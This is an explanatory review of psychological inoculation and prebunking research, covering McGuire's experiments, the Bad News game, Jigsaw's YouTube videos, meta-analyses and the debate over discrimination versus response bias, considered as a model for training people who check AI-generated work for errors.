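# Prebunking and inoculation games as a model for training people to spot AI errors

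## What is inoculation against misinformation, and what happens in a prebunking game?

Prebunking means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. The trainer warns them that someone will try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists also call this inoculation, because a vaccine works in a similar way. The best-known prebunking tool is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques common in fake news. Its makers hope that players will afterwards recognise those techniques in headlines on any subject, not just those in the game.

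A short game of this kind might be a model for training people who check AI-generated text, code or analysis before anyone uses it. Many of these reviewers are not experts in what they are checking, and nobody can tell them in advance which sentence will be wrong. But some kinds of error recur. For example, an AI system may cite a nonexistent source in a legal brief and do the same in a medical summary. If reviewers can learn to recognize these kinds of error the way players learn to recognize manipulation techniques, 15 minutes of training might help them catch errors that no trainer foresaw. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how inoculation affects people, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s.

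### McGuire's theory

The theory comes from William McGuire, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois. He began with the idea that people usually protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, and seldom collect reasons in favour. This leaves them most exposed on beliefs that nobody around them questions, which McGuire called cultural truisms. One of his examples was that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Someone who has never heard an argument against this is very sure of it but has no practice in defending it. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, likened such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, whose body has never had to fight anything off.

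A weakened virus stimulates the body's defences without overwhelming them, and McGuire wanted a mental equivalent. He chose to present a counterargument together with its refutation. For example, a person reads the objection that yearly check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, then reads in detail why it fails.

McGuire expected little from the obvious alternative, giving people more reasons for what they already believe. People who already believe in brushing their teeth see a lecture on its benefits as a waste of time, so they don't absorb much of it. A refuted objection gives them a small shock, which motivates them to shore up the belief.

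Later researchers split the treatment into two parts. The first is a forewarning that others will attack your position and that their arguments may be hard to answer. The second is a refutation in advance, usually of two or three counterarguments. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, distinguishes the forewarning from threat, which is the reader's own sense that the belief is vulnerable. A forewarning produces threat, but so does seeing an objection. Researchers usually hold that threat motivates people to build defences, though more of it does not seem to help once there is enough. Henderson and Pallett, in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, point out that McGuire never measured threat and that later researchers who did got conflicting results. Some psychologists now give more weight to how well people remember the lesson.

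McGuire's 1961 experiment shows both the strength of the method and a serious limit. He had 168 students read messages of about 600 words on four health beliefs, under the pretence of a test of analytic thinking. Some messages supported a belief, some raised two objections and refuted them, and some attacked the belief in earnest. The students then marked how far they agreed with each belief on a 15-point scale. These are the averages for students who read the defence before the attack, with two comparison groups at the top:

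| What the students read | Average belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| An attack, with no defence | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Supportive arguments and refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

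Refutation worked almost perfectly when the attack used objections that the students had already seen refuted, but it did nothing against new objections. This is a problem for training reviewers this way, because the errors they meet will seldom be the ones from the lesson.

In two earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between lesson and attack, refutation had also protected people against new objections, but this experiment took place in a single two-hour session. McGuire guessed that people whose belief has been shaken need time to work out their own reasons, so protection should grow at first and later fade. The bottom row of the table fits this guess, because those students were given supportive reasons and held up fairly well against objections they had never seen. But he made the guess after seeing the results, and the experiment had no delayed condition to test it.

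Before any attack, the students who had read only supportive arguments held their beliefs most strongly, at 13.48. Supportive arguments were the defence that protected least against an attack, so measuring beliefs only beforehand would have made the weakest defence look like the best.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities and found the same basic pattern. The students read the attack two to seven days after the lesson. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after supportive arguments and 2.22 with no lesson. For one of the two beliefs tested, the value of antibiotics, inoculated students did not differ reliably from students without a lesson (a fall of 1.06 against 1.40).

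Fransen and her colleagues also had trouble finding beliefs to test, because none of McGuire's original truisms scored high enough in their pilot study to still count as truisms. McGuire had warned that his findings might not carry over to beliefs that people know are controversial, where supportive arguments could work better because people would want them.

### From topics to techniques

McGuire's lessons were issue-based, meaning each prepared people for attacks on one belief. Researchers still write lessons like this. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which participants read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Issue-based lessons take a lot of work because every new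 falsehood needs its own text, which someone has to write before the falsehood spreads.

Technique-based inoculation teaches people about a method of misleading, such as emotional language or a false identity, on the theory that the method stays the same while the topics change. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes the aim as a "broad-spectrum vaccine". There was some earlier evidence that protection spreads, since other researchers had found that inoculation on one issue can strengthen related attitudes that the lesson did not address.

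Fransen and colleagues argue that this is a different process from inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's lesson gets people to think up arguments for something they believe, which makes the belief harder to change. A lesson on techniques teaches people to recognise manipulative messages but gives them no belief to strengthen. Fransen and colleagues add that a person may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it.

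Reviewers usually have no settled belief about the document they are checking. They need to recognize what is wrong with it, and recognition is the skill that technique-based lessons aim to teach. But this also means that the sixty years of evidence on defending beliefs supports using these lessons to train reviewers much less than the shared name "inoculation" suggests. The case has to rest mostly on the newer studies of technique-based training.

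Inoculation also comes in passive and active formats. In a passive format, people read a text or watch a video in which someone else does the refuting. In an active format, they produce some of the material themselves. McGuire had participants write their own counterarguments, and he thought the extra mental effort might strengthen the defence. Henderson and Pallett find evidence both for and against this. Games count as active, but in *Bad News* the player chooses among options written by the designers, which takes less effort than composing a rebuttal from scratch.

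### Playing Bad News

Cambridge researchers Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed *Bad News* with the Dutch media platform DROG and released it in early 2018. They had already tried the idea as a card game called *Fake News*, in which players work together to write a misleading article in the style of a given character. Henderson's study *The Misinformation Game* (2025) tested the card game on 118 people and found no significant improvement in their resistance to fake news, in contrast to earlier results.

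In *Bad News*, the player takes the role of a fake news producer. The makers' *Information Sheet* (2018) for teachers attributes the game's effect to putting players in the position of people who create bad information. The player starts as an anonymous social media user and ends up running a fictional fake news empire. The screen shows short texts, images and mock Twitter posts, each with a few possible responses. Two meters at the side show the player's follower count and credibility.

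The game has six scenarios. Each covers one technique and ends with a badge:

1. Impersonation, which means posing as a real person or organisation, for instance under a slightly altered username.
2. Emotion: material that plays on fear, anger or empathy to get attention.
3. Polarisation, or stirring up existing tensions between groups, such as the political left and right.
4. Conspiracy, where the player explains ordinary news events as the work of a small, secret and usually malicious elite.
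5. Discrediting opponents: when critics accuse the player of bias, the player attacks the critics or denies everything.
6. Trolling, which is deliberately provoking a reaction with bait, often by combining the earlier techniques.

In one of the game's first tasks, the player has to impersonate an authority figure, according to a Digital Trends report. The player picks a tweet to send in that figure's name, and a comment on the choice then appears on the screen. Players gain followers and credibility by making the choices a real producer of misinformation would make, and lose one or the other by practicing honest journalism. They also lose one or the other if they lie too blatantly or post something ridiculous, unless the game steers them onto another path. A player whose credibility reaches zero loses, and the final score is the number of followers.

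Under this scoring, crude lies fail along with honest reporting, so the player has to think about what makes a lie believable.

The game includes every part of McGuire's method in some form. It contains warnings about fake news. The dose is weak because the examples are humorous and exaggerated, which makes their flaws easy to see, and because the game takes place in a simulated network where nobody gets hurt. Refutation is harder to find, since no text disproves a false claim point by point as McGuire's messages did. The player instead learns how the trick works and has to use that knowledge to refute false claims later.

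Players are supposed to transfer what they learn in the game to headlines they haven't seen before. Suppose a player has built a following in the game behind a doctored username. Some days later, the player sees a tweet that appears to come from the television company HBO and claims that a salary dispute will delay the next season of *Game of Thrones*. The player may know nothing about the series or its actors' pay, but the username is slightly off, and having used that trick gives the player a reason to check it. Roozenbeek and van der Linden used this tweet as a test item. For transfer to occur, the new item has to carry a visible mark of the technique, and the player has to think of looking for it.

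### How researchers test the game

The first large test ran inside the game. A few minutes into play, a message invited players to join a scientific study. Those who agreed rated the reliability of six tweets and headlines on a scale from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and rated them again after playing. Four items, including the false HBO tweet, used techniques from the game. The other two were real news, one about President Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border and one about the date of Brexit. If players had simply become suspicious of everything, their ratings of the real news should have dropped too.

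More than 14,000 people completed both sets of ratings, but the study had weaknesses that a large sample doesn't fix. It had no control group, so we can't tell how the ratings would have changed if people had spent the 15 minutes on something else. The players were volunteers, and three quarters of them were men. The press release that recruited players also advertised a fake news "vaccine", which gave them a fair idea of the result the researchers hoped for.

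The items had a weakness too, because players may have recognized the two real ones, which were among the most widely reported stories of the period. In a post for the media blog Inforrm (2019), the game's makers described this as a general problem in the field, since people may know a headline is true or false simply because they remember it. Nobody could remember the false items, which were invented, but a player could have become much more distrustful in general and still rated both real items as reliable.

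Later experiments use a stricter design. Participants rate a set of headlines, then some play *Bad News* while the rest do an unrelated activity. Everyone then rates headlines again, and the researchers compare the two groups' ratings, adjusting for each person's first ratings. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, did this with 196 people and 18 fake headlines. Their control group played an unrelated game, so that the act of playing a game could not explain a difference between the groups. Maertens and colleagues used the same basic design with 674 people, randomly assigned them to groups, and tested some of them weeks later.

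Most of these studies report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If the trained group gives fake headlines an average reliability of 2.6, the control group gives them 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average trained person trusts fake headlines less than about 69 per cent of untrained people do. Some papers print d with a minus sign because the ratings go down. Because d measures a shift in ratings, readers can't work out from it alone how many more false headlines a person would reject.

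A lower rating for fake headlines does not prove that anyone has become better at spotting them. Suppose two players both rate fake headlines one point lower after the game, but the second player also rates true headlines one point lower. Only the first has improved in discrimination, the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. The second has changed in response bias, a general readiness to call items faulty. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make such judgements, measures the two separately. Its measure of discrimination is d′, which is different from Cohen's d.

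An experiment can separate the two only if it includes enough sound items alongside the faulty ones. The difference matters a lot in reviewing AI work, because a reviewer who rejects every document will catch every error but be of no use. It also matters for *Bad News*, because *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian news headlines from fake ones.

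## How large are the effects straight after training?

Straight after a prebunking game or video, people are noticeably better at naming the manipulation techniques it covered, and they rate false headlines as somewhat less reliable. Whether they share fewer false headlines is much less certain. Summaries of the research often group these three outcomes as "resistance to misinformation", but one can change without the others. For example, someone may recognise that a headline plays on fear and still believe it, or may disbelieve it and share it anyway as a joke.

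### Ratings after playing Bad News

Roozenbeek and van der Linden's first large study tested volunteers inside *Bad News*, without a control group. The average effect was d = 0.52, according to Basol and colleagues. The effects for single techniques were smaller, between 0.16 and 0.36. The average effect is larger because d is the shift in scores divided by their spread. A person's rating of one post depends partly on chance, such as whether the subject interests them. Averaging several ratings evens this out, so people's scores spread less widely and the same shift gives a larger d. A long test can therefore produce a larger d than a short one even if the training worked equally well.

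Basol and colleagues added the missing control group in the first randomised trial of *Bad News*, in which about half of the participants played *Tetris* instead. Ratings of the 18 fake posts fell by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale in the *Bad News* group and by 0.09 points in the *Tetris* group. The difference of 0.36 points is equivalent to each player rating six or seven of the 18 posts one point lower and the rest the same.

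Basol and colleagues report this as d = 0.60, which they calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings, about 0.6 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, 0.85 points, gives a d of about 0.42. Both calculations are legitimate, but the lower figure is the appropriate one for comparing the trial with a study that tested people only once, after training.

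The effect also varied by technique, from 0.58 for posts that discredit opponents to 0.14 for posts that polarise. Basol and colleagues suspect that the effect was smaller for polarising posts because the game lets players choose storylines that suit their own politics. Players also became more confident in their ratings (d = 0.52), but only if they had moved their ratings in the right direction. Every post in the test was fake, so the right direction was always down, and the trial cannot show whether players would have been just as confident in rejecting something true.

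The researchers had written those 18 posts themselves. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) used misinformation that had circulated on social media, such as a post about a shadow elite controlling the world, in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*. In their first experiment, 1,216 players rated nine posts inside the game, before and after playing. The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 out of 7 (d = 0.37), while ratings of the two real news posts fell less (d = 0.10).

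So the effect carries over to real examples, though this experiment again had no control group. The players were also sceptical from the start, with an average of 2.58, well towards the "unreliable" end. Those who had trusted the misleading posts most before the game changed most, but some of that change would happen without any training. People who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, because part of the first score was luck.

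Their second experiment is more relevant to training reviewers, because its false headlines did not use any of the six techniques in the game. The 968 players judged the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before playing, and of eight different headlines afterwards. Ratings of the false headlines fell from 2.52 to 2.41 (d = 0.10). This small drop appeared for only one of the two sets of headlines. For the other set, players who had finished the game gave almost the same ratings as players who had not started it (2.40 against 2.36).

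Roozenbeek and colleagues take this as a sign of partial protection against kinds of misinformation that the game does not teach, but the evidence for that is weak. This result also doesn't prove that protection is limited to the kinds the game teaches, because the two experiments differed in their headlines and in the question participants answered. Still, little protection carried over here, which matters to a trainer who hopes that lessons on a few kinds of AI error will help with all the others.

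### What a d of 0.3 or 0.8 means

If the scores of trained and untrained people both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, half of untrained people score above the untrained average. At d = 0.3, about 62 per cent of trained people score above that average, and at d = 0.8, about 79 per cent do.

An effect size can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen trained person does better than a randomly chosen untrained one. With no effect, that chance is 50 per cent. It rises to about 58 per cent at d = 0.3 and about 71 per cent at d = 0.8. Most results in this field are closer to 0.3, so many untrained people still do better than many trained ones.

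Roozenbeek and colleagues make the same kind of conversion for misinformation from social media, converting d = 0.37 to 64.4 per cent. They read this as the share of post-game scores below the pre-game average. However, they calculated d by dividing the average change by the spread of individual changes, so the figure is better read as an estimate of how many players lowered their ratings at all, with roughly a third not doing so.

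If the task is very hard, a person can beat the untrained average and still miss most of what is wrong.

### Ninety-second videos, in experiments and on YouTube

The largest body of evidence on recognising techniques comes from videos. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five videos of about a minute and a half. Each covers one technique:

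- emotional language
- incoherence, meaning arguments that contradict each other
- false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others
- scapegoating
- ad hominem attacks, which go after the person making an argument

The videos follow the usual inoculation recipe, with harmless examples such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

The researchers tested the videos in six randomised online experiments with nearly 6,500 Americans. Some watched an inoculation video and the rest watched one about freezer burn. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts. For each post, participants were randomly shown either a version that used the technique or a neutral one of similar content and length. They rated how much they agreed that the post used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it.

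The table gives the effects as Cohen's d. Each figure measures how much better the trained group distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, so people who rated every post lower would have shown no improvement.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
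| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Recognition improved most in every row. This is unsurprising, since the question named the technique the video had just explained. Some people in the control group may never have heard the term "false dichotomy", so part of the gain could come from learning it. Trust and sharing also depend on other things, such as whether the reader agrees with the post.

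Asking people whether a post is manipulative may make them more careful about what they share, which could distort the sharing results. When the researchers repeated the emotional language experiment, they varied the order of the questions and found no reliable difference. But each participant answered all three questions about every post, so even those who saw the sharing question first knew what the study was about after one post.

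The researchers then ran the emotional language and false dichotomy videos as advertisements on YouTube. Over 15 days, about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers a single headline and asked them to pick the technique it used from four answers. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as the only two choices. The researchers collected 11,432 answers from people who had seen a video and 11,200 from similar users who had not.

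The paper reports an improvement of "about 5% on average". The effect size is 0.09 on Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. This is just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. An h of 0.09 is at most about 5 percentage points, whatever the starting level. The false dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the emotional language video (0.05).

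*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a later field study on Instagram, gives the YouTube result as "about 5% to 10%". Five points is the fairer summary, because only one of the six headlines in the YouTube test, the one about schools and crime, could have come near 10 points. The Instagram study found a larger gain, 21 points, but only about 1 per cent of the users polled replied.

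Even the 5 points may slightly overstate the videos' effect. YouTube users could skip the advertisement, so the trained group included only people who chose to keep watching, while the comparison group wasn't selected this way. The YouTube test also had no neutral headlines, so a viewer who came away suspecting emotional language everywhere would have scored well on half of the questions.

This could still be worth the money as a public campaign. A view cost about five cents, so five more correct answers per hundred viewers cost about a dollar each. An employer with 20 reviewers wouldn't benefit from that scale and would need each of them to improve by much more.

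Much of the apparent fall in effect size between the experiments and YouTube may come from how the researchers measured it. In the experiments they averaged each person's answers over about ten posts, but on YouTube they had only one answer per person. A single answer is much noisier, which makes the standardised effect smaller for the same amount of learning. The conditions on YouTube were also harder, because viewers had wanted to see a different video, probably paid less attention, and answered a median of 18 hours later.

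Of the three outcomes, recognising a technique still has the strongest evidence, with consistent results from large randomised experiments, a replication and a field test. It also matters least by itself, because spotting a technique is only useful if it changes what a person believes or does.

### What the pooled studies add

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 experiments with 42,530 participants, covering both issue-based and technique-based lessons. Most of the experiments tested people immediately. The table gives their estimates, with the range that is reasonably compatible with the data:

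| Outcome | Pooled d | 95% range | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in misinformation | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.23 | 31 |
| Belief in accurate information | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.33 | 26 |
| Telling the two apart when judging credibility | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.28 | 12 |
| Willingness to share misinformation | −0.35 | −0.79 to 0.09 | 12 |
| Willingness to share accurate information | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 | 11 |
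| Telling the two apart when choosing what to share | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.24 | 8 |

On average, then, inoculated people believed misinformation less and accurate information slightly more. But the increase in belief in accurate information came almost entirely from issue-based lessons, which often state facts about the topic that the test then covers. Those lessons raised belief in accurate information by 0.40. Technique-based lessons, the kind that might suit reviewers, lowered belief in misinformation by 0.41, but their effect on belief in accurate information was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

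Results varied widely between experiments. For belief in misinformation, chance does not explain about 93 per cent of the variation. Part of the variation comes from how the experiments were designed. The average effect was −0.53 in experiments that tested people both before and after training, and −0.21 in those that tested them only afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may improve at a test simply by taking it twice.

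Some studies with disappointing results also seem to have gone unpublished. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect on belief in misinformation shrank from −0.36 to −0.14 and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on belief in accurate information fell from 0.20 to 0.04. Such corrections are rough when results vary this much, so −0.14 is hardly a better estimate than −0.36, but planning a training programme around the larger effect would be unwise.

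Lu and colleagues found no sign of missing studies in the two rows on telling misinformation from accurate information, but those rows draw on few papers. The 12 experiments on credibility come from five papers, and van der Linden co-wrote at least four of them. The eight on sharing come from two papers, one of which is the YouTube study, so they mostly repeat the results in the earlier table. But where Lu and colleagues could compare van der Linden's group with other teams on belief in misinformation, the other teams' average effect was no smaller.

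### Sharing, and noticing without a prompt

Nearly all of this research measures sharing by asking people whether they would share something. To measure actual sharing, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, showed a 30-second version of the emotional language video as an advertisement on Twitter and then tracked what people posted and retweeted. They found no meaningful change. In their pilot, 0.47 per cent of tweets with links led to unreliable sites, both among users targeted with the inoculation video and those targeted with a control video.

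These campaigns cannot settle the question, because Twitter's advertising system reached few of the intended users. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that only about 7.5 per cent could have seen a video, and they could not tell which ones. An effect on so few people would be undetectable among the other 92.5 per cent. They also found significant effects in opposite directions depending on which periods before and after the launch they compared, so they could easily have reported either a success or a failure.

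Simulated platforms avoid this problem because the researchers know who watched what, but studies using them have had conflicting results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on a mock platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labels marking posts as false did.

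Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They ran four randomised experiments with 3,832 people, who scrolled through a mock feed and liked or shared posts as they normally would. Partway through, participants had to watch either the emotional language video from the YouTube study or an unrelated one before they could continue scrolling.

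In two of the experiments, the feed consisted of real tweets, and the video did not reduce the sharing of emotional ones. This is only mild evidence against the training, because a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative, and people have no reason to avoid sharing a tweet like that. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used the invented posts from the YouTube study, with all five techniques mixed together. These posts were clear examples of manipulation, but people who had watched the video still shared the emotional ones as often as the control group.

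The video reduced sharing only when the feed after it contained just emotionally manipulative posts and harmless ones, with no other manipulation techniques. The effect there was d = 0.16, not far from the 0.21 that the YouTube researchers had first found for sharing. People typically shared one post or none in all of these experiments, which left little sharing to reduce, but this was equally true of the experiment that found an effect.

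Wang and colleagues think the difficulty is applying the lesson without a prompt. In most tests of inoculation, participants answer a question about manipulation under each post or see a single post filling the screen, so they know what to examine and when. In a feed, they have to notice for themselves that the lesson applies. The mixed feed made this harder by adding kinds of manipulation that the video had not covered.

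A reviewer reading a long AI-written report is in much the same position. Several kinds of error are scattered among many sound sentences, and nobody stops at each sentence to ask whether the source exists or the sum is right. If Wang and colleagues are correct, a checklist that makes reviewers ask those questions could matter as much as the lesson.

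## Do players learn to tell true from false, or to distrust everything?

People rate false headlines as less reliable after playing *Bad News*, a result that Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) replicated. But the change could come partly or entirely from response bias, a general readiness to call headlines false.

Psychologists disagree about how much the games improve players' judgement. Critics at the University of Southampton reanalysed the game experiments in 2023 and found that the games mostly made players more suspicious. Two years later, a team that includes van der Linden reanalysed a larger set of experiments and found that players' judgement improved without their becoming more suspicious. Both teams relied on data from van der Linden's research group, so the disagreement is largely about which experiments to include and which headlines make a fair test.

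### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose people sort headlines into true and false. A hit means calling a false headline false, and a false alarm means calling a true headline false. Signal detection theory combines the two rates in two ways:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1.

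The formulas are based on a model in which every headline arouses some suspicion, and a person calls it false once that suspicion passes a cut-off. Discrimination is measured by d′, which is how much more suspicion false headlines arouse on average than true ones. It is zero for someone who calls true headlines false as often as false ones. Response bias is measured by c, the position of the cut-off, which falls as a person becomes more willing to call headlines false.

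Here is an invented player before the game, with two possible results afterwards:

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| After, if better at discriminating | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

False headlines lose the same amount of credibility whether players learn to tell true from false or just become more suspicious. But a player who is merely more suspicious catches 15 more of every 100 false headlines and also wrongly rejects 15 more of every 100 true ones.

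Whether that is a good trade depends on how common falsehoods are. If a reviewer checks 1,000 AI-written statements and 100 of them are wrong, the same change would catch 15 more errors but also flag about 135 more correct statements. This could still be worthwhile if a missed error is serious and a flagged statement takes a minute to look up. But an employer could probably get the same result without a game by telling reviewers to be stricter.

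Subtracting one percentage from the other is an unreliable shortcut. If the suspicious player became even more suspicious, the rates might reach 93 and 50 per cent. The gap would shrink from 53 points to 43, though d′ would still be 1.5. Seabrooke and colleagues make the same objection to studies that subtract the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true ones.

Most game experiments use a seven-point scale instead of a true-or-false choice. The critics therefore treat each point on the scale as a cut-off and plot both rates at each one as a curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't assume that suspicion varies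 as much among true headlines as among false ones.

The critics measure response bias with B″D, which runs from −1 to 1. It has the opposite sign to c as defined above, so a higher B″D means that people call more headlines false.

### The critics' reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, searched for studies of fake news games in which people rated both true and false items. Five of 41 candidate papers met their criteria. Four tested *Bad News*, and one tested *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

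One of the five was the first randomised trial of *Bad News*, by Basol and colleagues. Their paper gives results only for the 18 fake posts, although participants also rated true items.

The table shows what happened to both measures. "After" is the average of all the tests that followed the game.

| Group | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first large study | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
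| *Bad News*, first randomised trial | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group of that trial | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, study with two headline sets: set A | 480 in total | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| The same study: set B | 480 in total | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, trial with repeated tests | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Control group of that trial | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
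| *Bad News*, second trial by the same team | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Control group of that trial | 56 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, study without a control group | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, study with a control group | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group of that study | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Players called more headlines false after the game in all eight comparisons, and the change was statistically significant in seven. They got significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones in only three: the first large study and the two studies of *Go Viral!*. In the *Go Viral!* study with a control group, people who hadn't played the game improved nearly as much, so the game was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

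Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false, as long as the true and false items are comparable. They add that a shift in response bias may occur because players apply a stricter standard or because true and false headlines both seem less plausible to them.

The table is less negative than this conclusion, though. The AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in seven of the eight comparisons and stayed level in the other. Where there was a control group, players gained 0.01 to 0.03 more than the controls, which would mean putting one to three more of every hundred true-false pairs in the right order. Rounding could account for some of this. But groups of 50 to 150 people are too small to detect such a gain reliably, so the lack of a significant result in one trial doesn't rule it out.

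The critics also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no change" and "some change". For players in the first randomised trial, the data fit "no change" about six times better, which is moderate evidence against an improvement. That ratio depends on how large an improvement the analyst expects, and a very small improvement is hard to distinguish from none.

### Why two famous headlines are not enough

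The first large study had more than 13,000 participants, but it seems to be weaker evidence of improvement than its size suggests. Its two true headlines were famous news stories, and Seabrooke and colleagues point out that players rated them near the top of the scale even before the game.

If the true headlines in a test are well known, a player who has only become more suspicious can seem to have become better at telling true from false. The suspicious player in the earlier example called 69 per cent of false headlines false before the game and 84 per cent after it, and also rejected more true ones. If the test had only two true headlines and the player had heard of both, the player would accept them before and after the game, so the false-alarm rate would be zero both times.

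The value of z at zero is minus infinity, so analysts usually add half a false alarm and one extra headline, which changes the false-alarm rate from zero out of two to one in six. Because that rate stays at one in six, d′ appears to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.0, even though the player has not become better at telling true from false. The test had no true headline that the player's added suspicion would lead them to flag as false.

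Obscure true headlines avoid this problem, but using only two gives a very rough measure, because a person's false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Maertens et al. (2020) found that the average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7 among 58 *Bad News* players (d = −0.46). They called this measure unreliable because it had too few items, and pointed to a related study in which ratings of real news rose. Their objection is fair, but it applies equally when ratings of a few real headlines hold steady, which researchers have taken as proof that players did not become cynical.

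### Tests by other teams

*Mixed news about the bad news game* (Graham and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications with *Bad News*, each run by a different team of students at the University of Victoria in Canada. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, the 353 undergraduates included a control group, and the results matched the critics' account, with a clear shift in response bias (p < .001) and no detectable change in discrimination (p = .70). The evidence is useful because it comes from neither the game's makers nor the critics in Southampton.

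The strongest result in the game's favour came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people recruited through universities. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by d = 0.45. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. If the later headlines were easier, scores would have risen even if people had learned nothing.

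Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian nationals and gave half of them the two headline sets in reverse order. Each set had six false headlines and only two true ones. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias did not change significantly either. A quarter of the participants couldn't identify the game's badge for trolling afterwards, but excluding them did not change the results.

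The 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order did not show the original gain, though they should have if easier headlines had produced it. There was only weak evidence that they became slightly more suspicious. So the headlines' order doesn't fully explain why Iyengar and colleagues found such a large improvement. They recruited participants in a different way, and their headlines were newer at the time, but nobody has tested whether either difference mattered.

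The repeat had no control group and was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but not a very small one. Its estimate for discrimination was −0.04, a very slight fall, with a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.1. A gain of 0.45 therefore looks unlikely for people like these participants, but the result is compatible with the smaller gains in the critics' table.

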